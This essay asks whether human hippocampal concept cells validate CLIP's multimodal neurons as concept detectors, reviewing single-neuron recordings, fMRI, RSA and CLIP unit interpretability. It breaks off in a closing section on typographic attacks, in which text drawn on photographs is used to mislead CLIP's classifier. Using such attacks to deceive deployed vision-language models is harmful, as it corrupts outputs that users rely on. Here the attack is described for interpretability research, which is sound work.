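# Can concept cells in the human hippocampus validate CLIP's multimodal neurons as concept detectors?

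## What are concept cells, CLIP's multimodal neurons and brain-similarity scores?

Concept cells are neurons in the human medial temporal lobe (MTL), which includes the hippocampus. Each responds selectively to one person, place or thing, including different pictures of it and its name. The most famous is the "Halle Berry" neuron. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded it in the right anterior hippocampus of a patient with epilepsy and described it in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. It fired when the patient saw photographs of the actress, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman or her written name. It did not respond this way to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry.

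CLIP is an artificial neural network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported that some of its units (artificial neurons) behave similarly to concept cells, and named them multimodal neurons. Their main example is a "Spider-Man" unit, number 244 in the penultimate layer of a mid-sized CLIP model. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in the Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the unit bears a "remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron.

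Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, took the resemblance to brain scans. If the hippocampus has concept cells and CLIP has units like them, they reasoned, then CLIP should match hippocampal activity better than a network trained on images alone. Multimodal models, taken as a group, did match it better. That success invites an inference in the opposite direction:

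1. The human hippocampus contains concept cells.
2. CLIP and models like it match scans of the hippocampus better than other models do.
3. So CLIP's multimodal neurons are concept detectors.

A concept detector here is a unit whose activity selectively signals one concept, whatever the format, and which the network uses for that purpose. Choksi and colleagues started from something close to step 3, writing that similar concept cells had already been "discovered" in CLIP, rather than arguing for it from their scans. Their study therefore cannot count as an independent check on that description unless the inference from steps 1 and 2 is sound on its own.

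### Recording from neurons and scanning the brain

Each half of the brain has a hippocampus, deep on the inner side of the temporal lobe. The hippocampus and the structures around it, the amygdala and the entorhinal, perirhinal and parahippocampal cortices, make up the medial temporal lobe (MTL). The MTL receives input from the later stages of the visual pathway, but it matters more for memory than for sight. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) cites the patient H.M., who could not form new memories after surgeons removed the MTL on both sides but still did about as well as other people on perception tests.

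Researchers may not implant electrodes in healthy people's brains, so what we know about single neurons in the human MTL comes from people who need the electrodes for medical reasons. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how this works in people with epilepsy. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of them. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures begin. When scans and scalp electrodes don't locate it, they implant thin depth electrodes at sites chosen solely for clinical reasons, then wait between a few days and a couple of weeks for seizures. Each electrode contains microwires 40 micrometres wide that protrude 3 to 5 millimetres from its tip.

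A microwire picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of several nearby neurons at once. Software then sorts the spikes by shape and assigns each to a neuron. This step is important for studying concept cells because they rarely fire. In one 16-minute recording with 17,439 spikes, a neuron that fired selectively for a picture of the Taj Mahal accounted for about 1 per cent of them, and Rey and colleagues could not see its response before sorting. Sorting does not always isolate single neurons. Of the 993 signals that Quian Quiroga and colleagues collected from eight patients, 343 came from single neurons and 650 from small groups that they could not separate.

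To find what a neuron responds to, researchers show the patient about a hundred pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, six times each. A few hours later, they return with new pictures of whatever the neuron responded to, and often its written name. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded signals from 1,415 neurons in 17 patients. They call a neuron "selective" if it responds to exactly one of the pictures, and a concept cell only if it also responds to the written name. They add that any of the unresponsive neurons might have proved to be a concept cell if the set had included the right picture.

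Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires no surgery and covers the whole brain, but it measures the activity of neurons only indirectly, through the oxygen level of the blood. Its smallest unit is the voxel, a small cube of tissue. According to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*, a voxel can represent a million or so cells. The signal also does not simply follow the firing of neurons. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) describes recordings in which the blood response continued undiminished even though the neurons had stopped spiking entirely. Logothetis warns that where very few neurons carry a function, it may be impossible to deduce from fMRI what the area does.

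Concept cells are nearly the worst case for this method because neighbouring neurons in the MTL typically respond to unrelated things. The neuron next to one that responds to Halle Berry might respond to a landmark, and a signal that pools both with a million others shows neither response. Arruda and Quian Quiroga conclude that population-level methods cannot observe these responses. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and work around it by comparing patterns over many voxels with patterns over many units.

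### How CLIP learns

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, and each layer takes its input from the one before. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. The output is the unit's activation, which researchers can summarise as a single number for each input image. Training adjusts the weights. CLIP's later layers each have thousands of units.

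Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two separate networks, an image encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers and a text encoder that does the same for a caption. The text encoder is a transformer, the design behind most language models. They tried both a ResNet, a standard convolutional network for vision, and a Vision Transformer as the image encoder, and trained eight versions of different sizes. In each version, a final linear map converts each list into a vector of length 1, called an embedding, in a space shared by images and text.

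The training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Radford and colleagues first tried to make a network predict the words of each caption, which it learned slowly. They then gave it an easier problem: given a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions in a jumble, work out which caption belongs to which image. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$. Because both have length 1, their dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them, a measure of similarity that runs from −1 to 1. CLIP minimises the loss

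$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The loss falls as both approach 1, so training moves the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs farther apart, which is why the loss is called "contrastive". The learned number $\alpha$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. A model that gave every pairing the same similarity would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, or about 10.4.

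The loss depends only on similarities between final embeddings, so no term in this formula refers to a unit inside either encoder. The loss falls when CLIP places a photograph of a spider near a caption about spiders, whether one unit, fifty units or a pattern across a whole layer produces this result. The formula also doesn't require the image encoder to recognise written words, but Radford and colleagues list reading text in images among the skills CLIP acquired during training, presumably because words in a picture often help to identify its caption.

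### What "multimodal" refers to

People use "multimodal" to describe how a model is trained, how an artificial unit responds and how a brain cell responds. Inferring from brain scans that CLIP's units are concept detectors is more convincing if the reader overlooks the differences between these uses.

Multimodal training means training a model on two or more kinds of data together. CLIP was trained this way, and so was VirTex, another model that Choksi and colleagues tested, which learned by writing captions for images. The term describes how the whole network was trained, so it would apply even if no single unit responded to both a picture and a word.

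Goh and colleagues call unit 244 multimodal because it responds to photographs, drawings and pictures of words, all of which reach it as pixels. They say that "text" here means text in an image, which the vision side processes. Captions never reach unit 244 because they go into the text encoder, which has its own units. The two networks meet only in the shared space at the end.

For a neuron in the brain, "multimodal" can mean more than this, because the neuron may respond to more than one sense. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 study by Quian Quiroga and colleagues in which a hippocampal neuron fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, for her written name, and for her name spoken by a computer. It also quotes their report of a neuron that did the same for Saddam Hussein. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes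 a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, its odour and its written name.

The evidence on the Halle Berry neuron was all visual, including her written name, so to that extent it is fair to compare the neuron with the Spider-Man unit. Both respond alike to a picture of something and to its written name, which can be called cross-format invariance. A spoken name has no counterpart in CLIP's image encoder. Goh and colleagues suggest that the closest equivalent is the alignment between CLIP's two encoders, which they find less interesting because the loss trains for exactly that.

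Choksi and colleagues grouped whole models by training method and concluded that "multimodality" was the key component in explaining hippocampal activity. Their finding concerns multimodal training; they did not measure whether any individual unit responds to the same concept across formats, and the people in the scanner saw only pictures. Even the finding about whole models needs care. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024), which used similar comparisons to look for places where the brain combines sight and language, notes that without the right contrast one could conclude only that multimodal architectures are "generically helpful".

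### What a match with the brain could validate

A brain-similarity score measures how well a model's activations match recorded brain activity for the same stimuli. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Choksi and colleagues used, computes the distance between every pair of stimuli in the brain and in the model, then correlates the two tables of distances (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013, *Representational geometry*). Kriegeskorte and Kievit list among RSA's advantages that it doesn't require matching individual neurons to model units, but this is a drawback for questions about a single unit. An encoding model is a regression that predicts each voxel's response from features such as a model's activations (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*).

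A brain-similarity score measures how far a model and a brain region treat the same stimuli as similar and the same stimuli as different. If the score is high and the data are good, it is reasonable to conclude that the model as a whole resembles the brain region in this sense.

A more ambitious claim is that the model contains a concept code, meaning that some of its activations carry information about what a thing is that stays the same across photographs, drawings and names. Resemblance to a brain region does not guarantee this. A model and a brain could both separate photographs of animals from photographs of vehicles because animals look alike. Their tables of distances would then partly agree, even if neither had linked an animal to its name.

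The claim at issue, that this particular unit encodes this particular concept, is narrower and harder to establish. Unit 244 would have to stand for Spider-Man, spiders or some other definite thing, and CLIP would have to use it accordingly. If so, CLIP would contain at least some concept code, but CLIP could also represent a concept without giving it a unit of its own. For example, OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they looked for a "San Francisco" unit and did not find one. They believe the information lies in a direction across many units or in some more complicated arrangement. Similarly, Goh and colleagues report that the vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own and are represented by a combination of units.

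*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that a network with more independent concepts than units cannot give each concept its own non-overlapping direction. Concepts therefore often spread over several units, and single units often help represent several concepts. This means a network can represent concepts well even if its individual units are hard to label. Goh and colleagues thought the term "concept neurons" might lead people to overinterpret the units, and preferred to compare them to topics, which include a theme and its associations.

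Choksi and colleagues also compared the hippocampus with a different CLIP model from the one that contains the Spider-Man unit. They used RN50, the smallest ResNet version. The Spider-Man unit, unit 244, is in RN50x4, which was trained separately and used roughly four times the computation. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but which people have a dedicated unit varies between models, and Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found one in every model.

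## What do concept cells in the human brain respond to?

To test a suspected concept cell, researchers check that it fires for one person or thing in several forms, such as new photographs and the name, and that it does not fire for anything else. Both checks are open to dispute, because few neurons pass the test with names and a patient can view only a small fraction of the things they know. As is usual in this literature, the neuron counts below include small groups of neurons that spike sorting could not separate.

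### Pictures, written names and spoken names

Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested how neurons responded to pictures and written names in 2005, and added spoken names in 2009. One neuron, in the left hippocampus, fired for Oprah Winfrey and, according to *An extension of the localist representation theory*, less strongly for Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, fired only for Saddam Hussein among the pictures, text and sounds in the set.

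Those studies presented each item only six times, too few to tell whether a neuron responds equally to every picture of the same person. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented each item 30 times while recording 450 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala of six patients. They again used three pictures, the written name and the spoken name.

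A response had to meet three criteria. The neuron's firing rate had to rise at least four standard deviations above its baseline average and stay there for 75 milliseconds. In the half-second after that rise began, the neuron had to fire at least two spikes on the median trial, and its spike count had to exceed the baseline by five standard deviations. The increase also had to be consistent enough across trials to pass a statistical test at p < 0.01. Once a neuron had responded to one item for a given person, its spike count for that person's other items had to exceed the baseline by only four standard deviations. This relaxed rule raised the number of responses from 134 to 159, which makes the neurons look slightly more consistent across formats than they would under the strict rule.

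Only 35 of the 450 neurons responded to anything, and together they responded to 47 identities. One neuron in the left hippocampus went from about 4 spikes a second to about 14 for every picture of the actor Jackie Chan and for both his written and spoken name. For 36 of the 47 identities (77 per cent), the neuron responded more to the three pictures of that person than to pictures of other people. Neurons responded to the written name for 38 per cent of the identities and to the spoken name for 45 per cent. They responded to the pictures and both forms of the name for only 28 per cent.

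Niediek and colleagues found a similar drop between pictures and names in their 2026 study of sleep. Of 1,415 neurons, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name:

| Region | Neurons that responded to one picture | Also responded to its written name | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 | 43% |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 | 12% |
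| Total | 314 | 86 | 27% |

The Halle Berry neuron is therefore unusual even among very selective neurons. Nearly three-quarters of the neurons that responded to a single picture did not respond to the name of what it showed, and the 86 that did were 6 per cent of all the neurons recorded. The true share could be somewhat higher, because responses to names are slower than responses to pictures and often differ in strength, so a weak response to a name can fall below the threshold. Even so, a neuron's response to one picture is poor evidence that it will respond to the name.

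### What a response to one picture in a hundred can establish

Researchers found most of these neurons in half-hour screening sessions, each with about a hundred pictures. Suppose a neuron fires for a picture of a particular actor and for none of the other 99. It might still fire for some of the thousands of things the patient knows but wasn't shown, so this result is only weak evidence that the neuron responds to that actor alone.

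If a neuron would fire for a fraction $\alpha$ of the people, places and things a patient knows, and the pictures are a random sample of these, the probability that it fires for none of the 99 other pictures is $(1-\alpha)^{99}$. This probability is 37 per cent if $\alpha$ is 1 per cent, and still about 5 per cent if $\alpha$ is 3 per cent. For a patient who knows 10,000 people, places and things, a neuron with $\alpha$ of 1 per cent would fire for a hundred of them but would often appear to respond to just one.

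Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, call this fraction the neuron's sparsity. They estimate that measuring a very low sparsity directly would take thousands of different stimuli for a single neuron, too many to show a patient in hospital. But researchers have recorded many neurons, and they can infer something about how sparsity varies between them by counting how many responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on.

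Waydo and colleagues, cited by Rey and colleagues, estimated that a familiar person or thing makes about 0.2 per cent of MTL neurons fire. So, across many stimuli, the average neuron fires for about 0.2 per cent of them, or 20 out of 10,000. However, Waydo and colleagues assumed that every neuron responds to the same fraction of stimuli. Magyar and Collins found that a model with this assumption fit published response counts extremely poorly. More neurons than expected under the model responded to no pictures, and more responded to several.

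They then allowed for two populations. If a fraction $f_i$ of the neurons has sparsity $\alpha_i$, the probability that a randomly chosen neuron responds to $k$ out of $S$ pictures is

$$P(k)=\sum_{i} f_i\binom{S}{k}\alpha_i^{k}(1-\alpha_i)^{S-k}.$$

This two-group model fitted the hippocampus very well but fitted other regions less well, especially the parahippocampal cortex. In the hippocampus, 7 per cent of neurons had a sparsity of 2.6 per cent, and the other 93 per cent had a sparsity of about 0.1 per cent. The average across both groups is about 0.3 per cent, close to the older estimate, but hardly any neurons have a sparsity near that average.

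With these values, the formula predicts that about 85 per cent of hippocampal neurons should respond to none of 100 pictures and about 10 per cent to exactly one. Roughly six out of seven of the neurons in that 10 per cent should come from the very selective group. This supports the idea of concept cells, since a neuron that looks selective in a screening session probably is. However, a neuron with a sparsity of 0.1 per cent would still respond to ten things out of 10,000.

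The other things a concept cell responds to are often related to the one that the researchers found. In the 2020 recordings, 7 of the 35 responsive neurons fired for more than one identity, including one that fired for three television celebrities. Rey and colleagues cite earlier work from their group, which estimated that a neuron that fires for one person has about a 4 per cent chance of firing for a closely associated person, as Hillary Clinton is with Bill Clinton, and a chance below 1 per cent of firing for someone with no such link. A neuron that fires for two associated people usually fires about as strongly for both, so researchers cannot tell from its activity alone which of them the patient is looking at.

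### The grandmother-cell debate

This question of exclusivity is central to an older dispute. In 1969 Jerry Lettvin introduced the term "grandmother cell", which came to mean a neuron that responds to a single complex thing, such as one's grandmother. Jeffrey Bowers, who defends the idea, adds that such a neuron does not directly help represent anything else. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues from the MTL findings that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who discovered the Halle Berry neuron, reject that reading and describe the code as sparse.

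The recordings support Quian Quiroga and colleagues if the term is used in Bowers's strict sense. A neuron that fires for three celebrities helps represent more than one thing. Many neurons must also respond to each familiar person, because electrodes pick up perhaps a hundred of a patient's many millions of neurons and would almost never find the right one if only one responded to each person.

*An extension of the localist representation theory* avoids the first problem by widening the definition of a grandmother cell. It counts categories such as animals and houses as concepts, so a neuron that responds to all animals also qualifies. This makes the claim much easier to support, but it drops the idea that made grandmother cells controversial, that a neuron stands for one individual.

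Magyar and Collins also question whether a neuron that fires for only one person in every test must represent that person. It might instead represent a particular memory in which the person appears. A photograph and a name could both call up that memory, so firing in response to both would not show which of the two the neuron represents.

### All-or-none or graded responses

Neurons in the later visual areas of the brain typically give graded responses. A neuron that responds to a face fires a little less as the face turns away, so its firing rate carries information about the view. Rey and colleagues tested whether neurons in the medial temporal lobe (MTL) keep this detail by comparing pairs of pictures of the same person that had both made the neuron fire. Only 20 per cent of the pairs differed significantly in the strength of the response, and 8 per cent differed in its timing. When they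 compared a picture with the written name, 35 per cent differed in strength and 44 per cent in timing.

They also trained a simple decoder, a program that predicts the stimulus from the number of spikes on a single trial. For 33 of the 35 neurons, it could distinguish people who made the neuron fire from people who did not. Only 7 neurons let it tell which of the effective stimuli the patient had seen. Rey and colleagues describe the code as nearly binary, meaning that a neuron is close to either its maximum response or its baseline.

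*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, a preprint, reports the opposite, that the response of concept cells fell off gradually as stimuli got further in meaning from what the neuron responded to best. The fall was steepest in the hippocampus. This experiment used a different, closed-loop design, in which the researchers analysed the spikes during the session and chose each new stimulus by how close it was in meaning to those that had already made the neuron fire.

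These results can be reconciled because the experiments varied different things. Rey and colleagues mainly compared different pictures of the same person, which keep the meaning constant, and found that responses stayed about the same. The closed-loop experiment varied the meaning in small steps and found that responses changed gradually. An ordinary screening set has few items close in meaning to any other, so a neuron with a narrow, steep tuning curve would seem to respond all-or-nothing. Liquorice and anise may be two such close items. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the piriform cortex, an area that processes smell, which responded to the smell, picture and written name of liquorice, and also to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets.

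If the responses are graded, "concept cell" is still a fair name for a neuron whose firing follows meaning across formats, but it would be wrong to treat each such neuron as a yes-or-no signal for a single concept.

Neurons that no one would call concept cells also carry information about meaning. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 neurons in 25 patients. Each patient saw the same 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories such as birds, clothes and fruit. Of the recorded neurons, 785 responded to at least one picture. In the hippocampus, 57 per cent of the responsive neurons responded to only one picture.

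Reber and colleagues then applied representational similarity analysis (RSA) to the neurons' responses. For each picture, they listed how strongly every neuron in a region fired, and measured the distance between two pictures as 1 minus the correlation between the two lists. In every region, pictures from the same category were closer together than pictures from different categories. In the hippocampus and amygdala, a clustering program recovered the categories almost perfectly without being given them. It also grouped them into larger families, such as animals and, in the amygdala, food.

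The most important result for comparisons with CLIP came from repeating the analysis with only the neurons that had failed the response criterion for every picture. The categories still appeared in the table of distances. Such a table can therefore be organised by meaning without any neurons that have a classic selective response, so finding one organised this way is not evidence of concept cells, even when the data come from single neurons.

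Similarly, as patients watch a film from beginning to end, few neurons respond reliably when a character appears, but a decoder that uses the whole population's activity can detect whether the character is on screen with better-than-chance accuracy. The decoder performs about as well without the responsive neurons.

### Could visual resemblance explain the responses?

Reber and colleagues checked that their categories did not simply reflect similar images, but they used measures such as the average difference between pixels, which cannot rule out more complex similarities. For example, most birds share a beak, feathers and a body shape, even when photographs of them differ pixel by pixel.

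Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, propose that many neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala respond to just this sort of resemblance. They call it region-based feature coding. To measure it, they used a version of ResNet that had learned to recognise objects in photographs:

1. They gave ResNet 500 pictures, ten from each of 50 categories, and took the activations in its last convolutional layer.
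2. They compressed these activations into a two-dimensional map on which pictures with similar features lie close together.
3. They recorded how strongly each neuron fired when patients saw each picture, and marked those firing rates on the map.
4. They looked for regions where the neuron fired more than it would if they shuffled the pictures at random.

Of 874 neurons, 89 had such a region, which covered on average about 22 pictures from five or six categories. A second experiment used other pictures and a map built with a different network, AlexNet. One neuron in that experiment is especially hard to interpret as responding to a concept. It responded to chairs and to a picture of apples in an indoor scene, but not to other pictures of apples. The picture it responded to lay among the chairs on the map. If researchers had shown this neuron only a few pictures of each thing, they might have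 called it a chair neuron.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues later built the map from brain activity instead, in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026). They recorded from electrodes in the ventral temporal cortex, a visual area that sends information to the MTL, and worked out which combinations of network features each electrode's signal followed. They used these combinations as the axes of the new map. Of 928 MTL neurons, 106 fired for pictures in a particular region of the map, which typically contained 20 to 30 pictures from 10 to 15 categories. Cao and colleagues see this as the step by which the brain turns detailed visual information into concepts.

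They also looked for the same effect using larger MTL electrodes, which pool the activity of many neurons. Only 16 of 511 recording channels showed it, fewer than they would expect by chance. They could therefore detect the pattern in single neurons but not in the pooled signal.

This is a good reason not to call neurons conceptual when researchers have tested them only with pictures. As the chair neuron shows, a neuron that responds to several members of a category may be responding to how they look. Appearance might also explain the responses of the 228 neurons in Niediek and colleagues' study that responded to one picture but not to its name.

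The account explains much less about neurons that respond to names. The words "Halle Berry" do not look like Halle Berry, so there is no reason for them to be near her photograph on a map of visual features. Neither of Cao's studies tested names. The 2025 study also deliberately used unfamiliar pictures with no personal relevance, whereas for screening sessions researchers usually choose people and places that the patient knows well. The account also does not cover every neuron in its own data. In the first study's main experiment, 37 of the 82 neurons that responded to several categories did so for categories in separate parts of the map.

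The map also reflects category as well as appearance. ResNet learned from category labels, which tends to make its later layers place members of a category together even if they look rather different. A neuron that fires for one region of the map could therefore be responding to appearance, meaning or both. To separate them, researchers would have to record the same neurons while people view pictures that look alike but differ in meaning, and names that share a meaning with a picture but look nothing like it.

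### Does the response depend on context?

Hippocampal neurons in rats and monkeys often change what they respond to when the surroundings or the task change. Brain scans of people also show that hippocampal activity varies with context. If concept cells also changed their responses with context, a neuron might stand for a person in one situation and something else in another.

In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) used short stories to test whether context changes how concept cells respond. They chose two people or places that made different neurons fire, and wrote two stories about each. In one story, the patient meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Nine patients learned the stories and then recalled them aloud. Of 737 neurons, 33 distinguished between the two people or places while the patients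 learned the stories, and 32 of these (97 per cent) showed no significant difference in response between the two stories about the same person or place.

Rey and colleagues report that 100 per cent of the neurons showed no effect of context during recall. This figure needs some care, because they could follow 22 of the 33 neurons, and only 16 of those still distinguished between the two identities during recall. The other six also showed no effect of context, but they no longer responded clearly to the person either. A decoder that used all the neurons gave the same overall result for the learning phase. It identified the person or place correctly 84 per cent of the time, but identified the story no better than chance.

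*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 3,109 neurons from 16 patients. On each trial, the patient read a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", then saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that fitted the question better. Each of the four pictures appeared many times after each of the five questions, so Bausch and colleagues could separate the effect of the picture from that of the question.

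The researchers found 597 neurons that responded differently to different pictures and 200 that responded differently depending on the question, with little overlap between the two groups. Only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations of picture and question. One of these fired for a picture of a train only when the question was which image was brighter. Chance alone would produce about three such neurons, so they exist but are rare.

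Responses to pictures depended on the question more often in the hippocampus than these totals suggest. Across all regions, 12 per cent of the neurons that responded to pictures also showed an overall effect of the question. In the hippocampus, 21 per cent did, and 10 per cent responded to specific combinations of picture and question. Part of the difference from Rey and colleagues' 3 per cent may be due to the task, because a question changes what the patient has to do with a picture and a story does not. Bausch and colleagues also presented each combination more times, which makes small effects easier to detect.

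Other studies suggest that what a neuron responds to can change. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons whose responses changed between a spatial task and a memory task. In one experiment from the 2025 study by Cao and colleagues, patients learned a set of pictures and then tried to recognise them among new ones. Of 116 neurons that responded to a region of the feature map during learning, only 30 also responded to a region during recognition, and for 16 of those 30 it was largely the same region. Each picture appeared only once in each phase, so noise could account for some of this instability.

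None of these experiments selected neurons by their response to names, so the results apply to neurons that respond to particular pictures, only some of which are concept cells. Context makes little difference to how most of these neurons respond. Bausch and colleagues found separate neurons that respond to context. A voxel pools both kinds, which could help explain why brain scans still show context effects.

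Concept cells can also fire when a person recalls a picture without seeing it. Niediek and colleagues (2026) had patients memorise a story made from pictures that had produced neural responses. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the seconds before the patients saw the picture they were trying to recall than when the patients recalled other pictures. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes an experiment by Cerf and colleagues in which patients saw two overlaid images, such as Jennifer Aniston and another actor, and tried to bring one forward by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the images according to the firing of four MTL neurons, and the patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. These results link the neurons to thought and memory, although recordings alone cannot show that a patient's memory depends on any particular neuron.

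Researchers learned this by choosing a neuron, changing the stimulus and recording the neuron's response. They tried new pictures and names when they suspected that a neuron followed appearance rather than identity, and changed the story or the question when they suspected that its response depended on the situation. Cao and colleagues used an artificial network only to arrange the pictures, and measured each neuron's responses directly. The evidence that the Halle Berry neuron responds to Halle Berry comes from recordings of that neuron, not from showing that the hippocampus as a whole resembles some other system.

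## What do CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to, and how closely do they match concept cells?

A unit in CLIP is much easier to study than a neuron in a patient. Researchers can read the unit's exact activation for any image, without electrodes or spike sorting, and can test as many images as they like.

### How the units got their labels

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models. They concentrated on RN50x4, the model with the Spider-Man unit, where this layer has about 2,560 units. They used three kinds of evidence to work out what a unit responds to:

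- images that a program had adjusted, step by step, to activate the unit as strongly as possible, a technique called feature visualisation
- the images in a large dataset that activated the unit most
- the English words that activated it most when drawn as images

Feature visualisation works badly for a unit that responds to several kinds of image, because the result may blend them or show only one. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" therefore adds a term that steers the generated image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. The units were then labelled by hand, based on hundreds of images and words that activated them.

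The labels include people, emotions, religions, holidays, brands, regions and colours. A "yellow" unit, for example, responds to the colour and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By contrast, a unit that detects people in Inception v1, an older vision network, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units from this layer to estimate how common interpretable units are. They judged 76 per cent interpretable (95 per cent confidence interval: 64 to 88 per cent) and 18 per cent polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. They could not explain the other 6 per cent.

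The sample was small, and the people who proposed the interpretation also judged the units. "Interpretable" also covers much more than concepts, including units that respond to an art style, a watermark or the letters "-ing", so 76 per cent is not an estimate of how many units respond to the same thing across formats. The nearest thing to such an estimate covers only geography. For 2.5 per cent of the units in RN50x4, the five words that activated the unit most were all geographic. By a looser count, about 4 per cent of units appeared to respond mainly to a region of the world.

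*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) describes a large experiment that relied on participants rather than the researchers' own judgement. They tried to interpret 84 randomly chosen units from each of several vision models, including a CLIP ResNet-50. Scale alone did not make units easier to interpret, so CLIP's huge training set does not guarantee that its units are clearer than those of other networks.

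### The Trump unit

The most thoroughly studied single unit is the one labelled "Donald Trump". Goh and colleagues divided its range of activations into equal bands and took the same number of images from each. Filling the most extreme bands can require checking millions of images. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted about 650 images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit.

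Over 90 per cent of the images that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. They included caricatures and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The unit responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

This is good evidence of precision: when the unit is very active, the image is probably about Trump. It says little about recall, the share of Trump images that make the unit very active. If $T$ means that an image is related to Trump and $H$ that the activation exceeds 30 standard deviations, the two are connected by Bayes' rule:

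$$\underbrace{P(H\mid T)}_{\text{recall}}=\underbrace{P(T\mid H)}_{\text{precision}}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(T)}.$$

Suppose that one image in 1,000 is related to Trump, and one in 20,000 activates the unit this strongly. If precision is 90 per cent, recall would be 0.9 × 0.00005 ÷ 0.001, or 4.5 per cent. The unit would miss more than 95 per cent of Trump images at this threshold, and the plot would not show this.

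Both rates in this example are hypothetical, but the sampling method cannot rule them out. Any Trump images that the unit missed would have activations near zero and be hard to find among ordinary images of everything else. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and partly addressed it by searching the web for photographs of well-known people giving speeches and comparing the unit's typical activation for each person. Activation was highest for Trump, but they kept only clear photographs of faces, which are probably the easiest cases.

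Recordings from patients have the opposite weakness. Researchers can run a small test of recall by showing a patient several pictures of the same person, but a screening set has far too few images to measure precision.

A label based on the strongest activations can also misdescribe what a unit usually does. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for a unit that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations were for flags, names and other national symbols of African countries, so someone who saw only those images would call it a unit for a region. Medium-strength activations, which are much more common, were mostly for people of African descent.

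### Words as pixels

CLIP has to read words from pixels, and Radford and colleagues found that it does this best on digitally rendered text that consists mostly of words.

Goh and colleagues tested which words the image encoder represents similarly by rendering words as images and comparing their activations. Two words can have a similarity of about 0.98 just because both are black text on a white background, so the researchers first subtracted the average activation over 10,000 English words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis", which is mainly similar in spelling.

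Some single units show the same mixture. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. An "angel" unit also responds to "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. The most likely link is the city's name, since a map of California has nothing to do with angels. Goh and colleagues call such units "conjoined", though they have not ruled out coincidence. Responding to both a word and a picture is therefore not enough to show that a unit encodes one concept, because shared letters can link two different concepts.

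### Do typographic attacks reveal a concept or a confusion?

If units respond strongly to words, writing on an object might change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They drew a short text eight times on each of 1,000 photographs, covering 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. They then classified the altered photographs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations. An attack succeeded if the probe ranked the intended class first.

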